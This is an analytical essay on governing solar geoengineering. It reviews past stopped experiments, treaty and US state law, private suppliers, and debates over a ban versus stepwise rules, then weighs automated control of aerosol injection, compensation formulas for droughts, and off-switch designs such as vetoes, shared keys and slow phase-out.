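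Small experiments offer some precedent for outsiders stopping a project. Harvard researchers who planned to release a few kilograms of particles from a balloon set up an independent advisory committee. Talati, who sat on the committee, recounts that the researchers called off an equipment test in Sweden after Indigenous Sami leaders objected and the committee advised against it, then cancelled the project in 2024. In Alameda, California, the city council stopped a sea-salt spraying experiment because officials and residents had not known its full scope, although independent studies found no harm.

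An earlier British project, SPICE, divided authority more formally. Public funders would release money for a balloon test only after an independent panel had assessed it against five criteria covering safety, public communication and possible future uses (Jinnah and Dove 2025, *Solar radiation management*). The lead researcher eventually cancelled the test, partly because of a patent involving a team member.

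In all three cases, people outside the research team had some power over the site or the money. Most people living under a stratospheric haze would have no such power, since the air bases and the government paying for them could be on another continent.

### The law in December 2026

The most specific international text is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity. As reproduced in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, the decision only "invites" governments to consider its guidance. The guidance is that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, except for small, controlled studies.

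The campaigners at ETC Group (2024) call the decision a moratorium. They point out that the parties reaffirmed it in *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024) and urged one another to implement it. Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, describes it more cautiously as discouraging large-scale geoengineering. The original wording and the parties' record both fit Hassan's reading better. Very few governments replied when the convention asked what they had done to follow the guidance, according to the later decision text in InforMEA's *climate related geoengineering*. The United States has never joined the convention.

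The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted nearly 50 decisions. *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway* (2026) does not include geoengineering in its list of scientific topics, so the earlier wording appears to be unchanged.

The ENMOD treaty, in force since 1978, is binding but narrower. It prohibits hostile uses of environmental modification that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects on another party, and it explicitly does not restrict peaceful uses. The treaty would probably not cover a government that said it was cooling the planet for everyone's benefit. It is less clear whether it would cover a government that grounded its aircraft to harm a rival, because the harm would come from ending a modification. Complaints go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two countries most able to deploy alone, have vetoes.

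Talks at the UN Environment Assembly have produced no agreement on solar geoengineering, binding or non-binding. Lazard counts two proposed resolutions, neither adopted. Switzerland led both, in 2019 and 2024. In 2024, some governments wanted a UN expert group to study the subject, while African states and others wanted a commitment not to use it.

Rules on geoengineering vary between countries and between US states. Mexico announced a ban on experiments in 2023, after the American start-up Make Sunsets released sulfur dioxide from balloons there. In the United States, a 1971 federal law requires people who modify the weather to report it. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Hiar (2026) reports in *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* that some of the pressure for bans comes from campaigners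 who are raising money and going to court. But Alaska is moving from a ban towards permits and close oversight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026).

None of these rules seems to mention automated control, although one of the many US state bills might. They regulate releases, experiments and hostile uses, regardless of who or what calculated the amounts, so a ban on releasing sulfur applies equally to programmes run by software and by a committee. But where a release is lawful, the rules do not require a person to approve the schedule, the operator to publish the objective, or anyone to keep a means of stopping the software. A state ban might also not prevent a company in Florida from running the control software for aircraft that took off elsewhere.

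### What private companies could end up controlling

*What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" for its balloon releases and had 13 months of cash left in December 2026. Its releases are far too small to affect the climate. Stardust is a more serious prospect. It has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). Talati adds that the company plans to patent its particle and has lobbied the US government.

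In late 2025, Talati criticised Stardust for having no outside oversight and no peer-reviewed publications. The company's researchers have since published proposals on safety, controllability and monitoring. This is an improvement, but the company's own proposals do not amount to outside oversight.

A supplier could acquire several of the seven powers without a seat on any committee. If one company sold a government engineered particles of the kind that Kushnir and co-authors discuss, along with the instruments that track them and the software that interprets the readings, that company would in practice control inspection and might also be the only party able to modify the algorithm. This is a general risk of buying a proprietary system, and Stardust has not publicly proposed to run a controller. A government could reduce the risk by requiring the supplier to hand over working code and calibration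 data, and by having a competitor reproduce the results before the first flight.

In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former political leaders and other public figures, recommended that for-profit institutions not lead research. It also called for a moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments, as *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* recounts, but neither recommendation binds companies.

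### Can anyone share these powers fairly?

Jesse Reynolds, a legal scholar, and others think that governance can grow step by step. Reynolds defines governance as the "goal-oriented, sustained and explicit use of authority to influence behavior". This definition includes permits, funding conditions and codes of conduct, which governments can start using long before they agree on a treaty. Jinnah and Dove similarly argue that solar geoengineering is far from ungoverned, though they find that most of the activity has been in a few rich countries.

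The political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues argued in 2022 that the present international system cannot control solar geoengineering fairly, because powerful states would not submit to a body in which weaker ones had a real say. They proposed a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which would commit governments not to fund the technology, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents for it or deploy it, and to oppose its adoption as a policy option in international bodies.

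Legal, social and natural scientists led by Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh extended the argument in November 2026. They conclude that international law requires a commitment not to develop the technology, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). Precaution ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable, but in their view only a deployment large enough to impose those risks could provide the evidence. They also reject the idea that taking part in overseeing research can substitute for the power to decide.

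That last point is an objection to a position close to Talati's. Talati wants research oversight to begin early, have the means to enforce its standards, and include the communities most exposed to climate change, especially those in the Global South. In *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise*, Frumhoff and Stephens (2018) had warned that experiments without such engagement could turn the intended beneficiaries against the research. Talati responds to proposals for a ban by arguing that if open research cannot succeed, companies or militaries will do the work in private. Supporters of a non-use agreement can reply that it would deny companies patents and customers, but for that to happen, the countries most capable of deployment would have to sign it.

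The Global South has no single position on geoengineering. African environment ministers called for non-use in 2023, and civil society groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America rejected geoengineering at the UN climate talks in Bonn in June 2026, as the Global Forest Coalition's *Not Our Solution* (2026) reports. Other researchers and officials from these regions want to take part in research. The field's supporters are also divided. More than 250 people attended a summit in Reykjavik in October 2026, and Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes deep disagreements there over money, governance and deployment.

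ARIA's simulations give Biermann's side some support. Strategic competition and sovereignty drove the negotiations, and the simulated governments used the vague line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. But two days of role-play is weak evidence about what governments could achieve in twenty years. Possible starting points for cooperation also emerged, such as shared research principles and better monitoring. Step-by-step governance therefore looks most plausible for inspecting data and code, and least plausible for choosing the target.

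None of these camps seems to have published a position on automated control, so their views on it are a matter of inference:

- A step-by-step approach suggests starting with an algorithm that only advises, and giving it more authority only after years of published comparisons between its advice and what people decided.
- Non-use rules out a working controller of any kind. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues would leave climate research unrestricted, which probably protects simulations of how aerosols behave, but they might well regard the design of an operational controller as development. They would also have reason to distrust an offer to let poor countries help choose the weights in an objective, if those countries could not stop the programme that used them.
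- Talati's approach suggests that oversight should cover software. So far, outdoor releases have attracted most of the scrutiny. A team could develop a complete controller in simulation without releasing a gram of anything, and committees that examine only outdoor experiments would never see it.

### The case for an automated authority, and the case against

Nobody seems to have published a full argument for putting an algorithm in charge of SAI, but a reasonable one can be made. A published rule commits its operators in advance. If the equations, gains and temperature record are public, any government can calculate next year's schedule for itself and notice if the operators inject an extra million tonnes without explanation. A minister facing an election after a record hot summer could not quietly order a colder year, because that would require openly changing the target. A rival government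 might also trust equations it can check more than another country's promises.

Most of these advantages come from publishing the rule and would remain if humans had to approve the decisions. A panel could publish the rule's figure, its own figure and its reasons for any difference. Automatic action also prevents anyone from departing from the rule quickly, which helps if the people in charge are the most likely source of harm but hurts if the most likely source is a bad sensor, a hacked record or a poorly written objective. MacMartin and colleagues' comparison with central banks supports using a panel, since central bankers use their own judgement.

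Automatic action also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a schedule dries out a region, the operators can say they followed the algorithm, its developers can say they implemented the objective, and the governments that wrote the objective can say nobody warned them. Requiring a named official to sign each schedule would provide someone to question and, if necessary, dismiss, though it would not make the schedule better.

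Publication is much less useful if the policy is learned. A published policy would still bind the operators, but a government that agreed to it would be committing to decisions it could not foresee, such as the response to an eruption. This objection applies much less to the standard controller.

A human panel can fall into approving schedules out of habit. A programme could test for this by mixing deliberately faulty schedules into practice sessions. It would need many such tests, because a panel that caught all ten planted faults could still be missing about a quarter of such faults, at the 95% confidence level, while one that caught all 60 out of 60 would probably be missing fewer than 5%. The panel would make only one real decision a year, so most of its experience would have to come from practice.

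The people who maintain the code could also gain unintended power. Suppose the target is the average temperature of a reference period, and a software update shifts that period forward by five years. If underlying warming is 0.2°C per decade, this raises the target by 0.1°C. The update might be described as routine maintenance, and each later schedule would still follow the published rule. A human panel could miss this too, so the change has to be caught before it takes effect. The body that approves changes to the target should also approve any change to the code or data that affects it, and a second team should rebuild the controller from its written description and compare the results.

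*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* says that governance needs effective control, the creation of knowledge and benevolent use, and finds that few proposals, if any, address all three thoroughly. An algorithm can improve control and leave a useful record, but benevolent use depends on who sets its target and who can switch it off.

### Who would pay for damage?

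No treaty sets out who must compensate a country that solar geoengineering harms, but general international law offers a starting point by requiring states to exercise due diligence to avoid harming others. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues point to recent advisory opinions confirming that precaution is part of that duty. Delegating the schedule to software would probably not release a state from the duty, because states normally answer for what their agencies do, however those agencies reach their decisions. A state that let software act without review, when it could not interpret the software's decisions, might even find it harder to show that it was diligent.

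Proving the cause of a particular loss would be much harder. Suppose a country counts a year as a drought if rainfall is in the driest 5% of years without injection, and that rainfall varies around its average in the usual bell-shaped way. Now suppose injection lowers the average by 0.3 of a standard deviation, without changing the variability. Droughts then occur in 8.9% of years. The share of droughts due to the programme is:

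(8.9 − 5) / 8.9 = 44%

A court that asked whether the programme had more likely than not caused a given drought would reject every claim, although the programme would have caused nearly half of all droughts. If the average fell by 0.5 of a standard deviation, the programme would cause 60% of droughts, and the same court would award full compensation for every drought, including the 40% that would have happened anyway.

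A compensation fund could avoid this by paying whenever rainfall fell below the agreed level, whatever the cause. Contributors would pay for some natural droughts, but injured countries would not have to win a scientific argument that might take decades. The fund would need rain gauges that both sides trusted, and it could not compensate people for losing a way of life. Payment by formula suits full automation better than injection does, because the fund can correct a mistaken payment the following year.

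Automated injection would at least improve the evidence about fault. If the operator kept every input, schedule and version of the code, investigators could rerun a disputed year and see whether a different reading or setting would have changed the injection. The rerun would not show how a different injection would have affected rainfall.

### Designing an off-switch

Many parties could be allowed to pause the software, including countries that had joined the programme reluctantly, as long as the aircraft kept flying the last approved schedule. Letting as many parties ground the aircraft would be riskier once an abrupt stop would cause a termination shock.

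If any one country could ground the whole fleet, it could threaten to do so unless it received money, trade concessions or a colder target. The threat would be most credible from a country that expected to suffer less than the others from the resulting warming. But if nobody could end the programme, countries that had agreed to a trial would be bound to it permanently. This dilemma gets worse as the amount of cooling increases, which is a reason to decide before injection begins who can switch the system off.

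There seems to be no published comparison of off-switch designs for an automated SAI programme. Three options illustrate the trade-offs.

Under **a veto on increases**, any member can stop injection from rising but cannot force it down. If emissions continue after a veto, temperature rises at the underlying rate of perhaps 0.2°C per decade, so no single country can cause a termination shock. The rule has to apply to each site as well as to the total, or an operator could move sulfur between hemispheres without triggering it. It should also exempt a return to the previous level after a temporary cut. Otherwise operators might hesitate to cut injection after a volcanic eruption, in case a member vetoed the return.

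The veto has two drawbacks. It does not help a country harmed by the existing level of injection. And while greenhouse gases are rising, holding temperature steady requires more injection almost every year, so one member could use its veto each time to bargain over the whole programme.

**A shared key.** Grounding the fleet requires several members to agree. Suppose seven regions each hold a key, and in any year each has a 5% chance of wanting to stop for reasons unrelated to the climate, independently of the others. The chance that enough of them want this in the same year is:

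| Keys needed | In one year | At least once in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | Almost certain |
| Two | 4.4% | 90% |
| Three | 0.4% | 17% |
| Four | 0.02% | 1% |

The 5% figure is invented, and the real risk with several keys could be much higher because allies would probably act together. The table mainly shows how much each additional key matters. Each additional key also makes it harder to stop the programme for a good reason. Under a three-key rule, two regions that the programme is badly harming would have to persuade a third that may be benefiting.

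A shared key also works only if physical control of the aircraft is shared. A country can always ground aircraft on its own territory, whatever it has signed, and software that prevented this would be alarming and easy to get round. If several countries had fleets, the others could replace the missing injection, but if only one country had a fleet, the other key holders would have no real power over the system.

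Under an automatic slow phase-out, members have to renew their consent, say every ten years. If too few do, injection declines gradually to zero, though members can reverse the decline. The flight schedule itself never expires. Phasing out each degree of cooling over 50 years adds about 0.2°C per decade to the warming that greenhouse gases are causing at the time.

This is the closest of the three to a real right to withdraw consent, but it's slow. Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management* (2026) cites a UN forecast that warming could peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. A programme that held it to 1.5°C would mask 0.7°C to 2.1°C of warming and take 35 to 105 years to phase out. Ten years after a vote to end the programme, a country that blamed it for failed rains would still be living with 71% to 90% of the injection.

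| Design | What one unhappy country can do alone | Warming it can cause alone | Who is left exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can ground the fleet | End the programme | Termination shock | Everyone |
| Veto on increases | Freeze injection at its present level | The underlying trend | Countries already harmed |
| Three keys out of seven | Nothing | None | Minorities without allies |
| Slow phase-out | Refuse to renew | None unless others also refuse | People who need relief soon |
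| Nobody can stop it | Nothing | None | Anyone who withdraws consent |

A programme could combine the three arrangements. While it produced only a little cooling, a small number of members could be allowed to stop it. Once cooling passed an agreed threshold, their right to stop it would be replaced by a veto on increases and a vote on renewal. An abrupt shutdown would then require three or four keys and be reserved for emergencies worse than the termination shock it would cause. The threshold would have to be based on the amount of warming being masked, because a fixed number of years could end before or after an abrupt stop became dangerous.

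The algorithm should have no part in deciding whether it keeps running. People would need its estimate of how much warming a stop would cause, but they should also get an estimate from another source. Otherwise, they would have little basis for disagreeing with the system's forecast. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers scenarios set in 2036 for testing such arrangements. In one, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can establish whether the accusation is true. Members of a programme without independent monitoring could face the same problem if someone claimed that the controller had failed. They would have to decide whether to turn their keys without knowing whether the claim was true.
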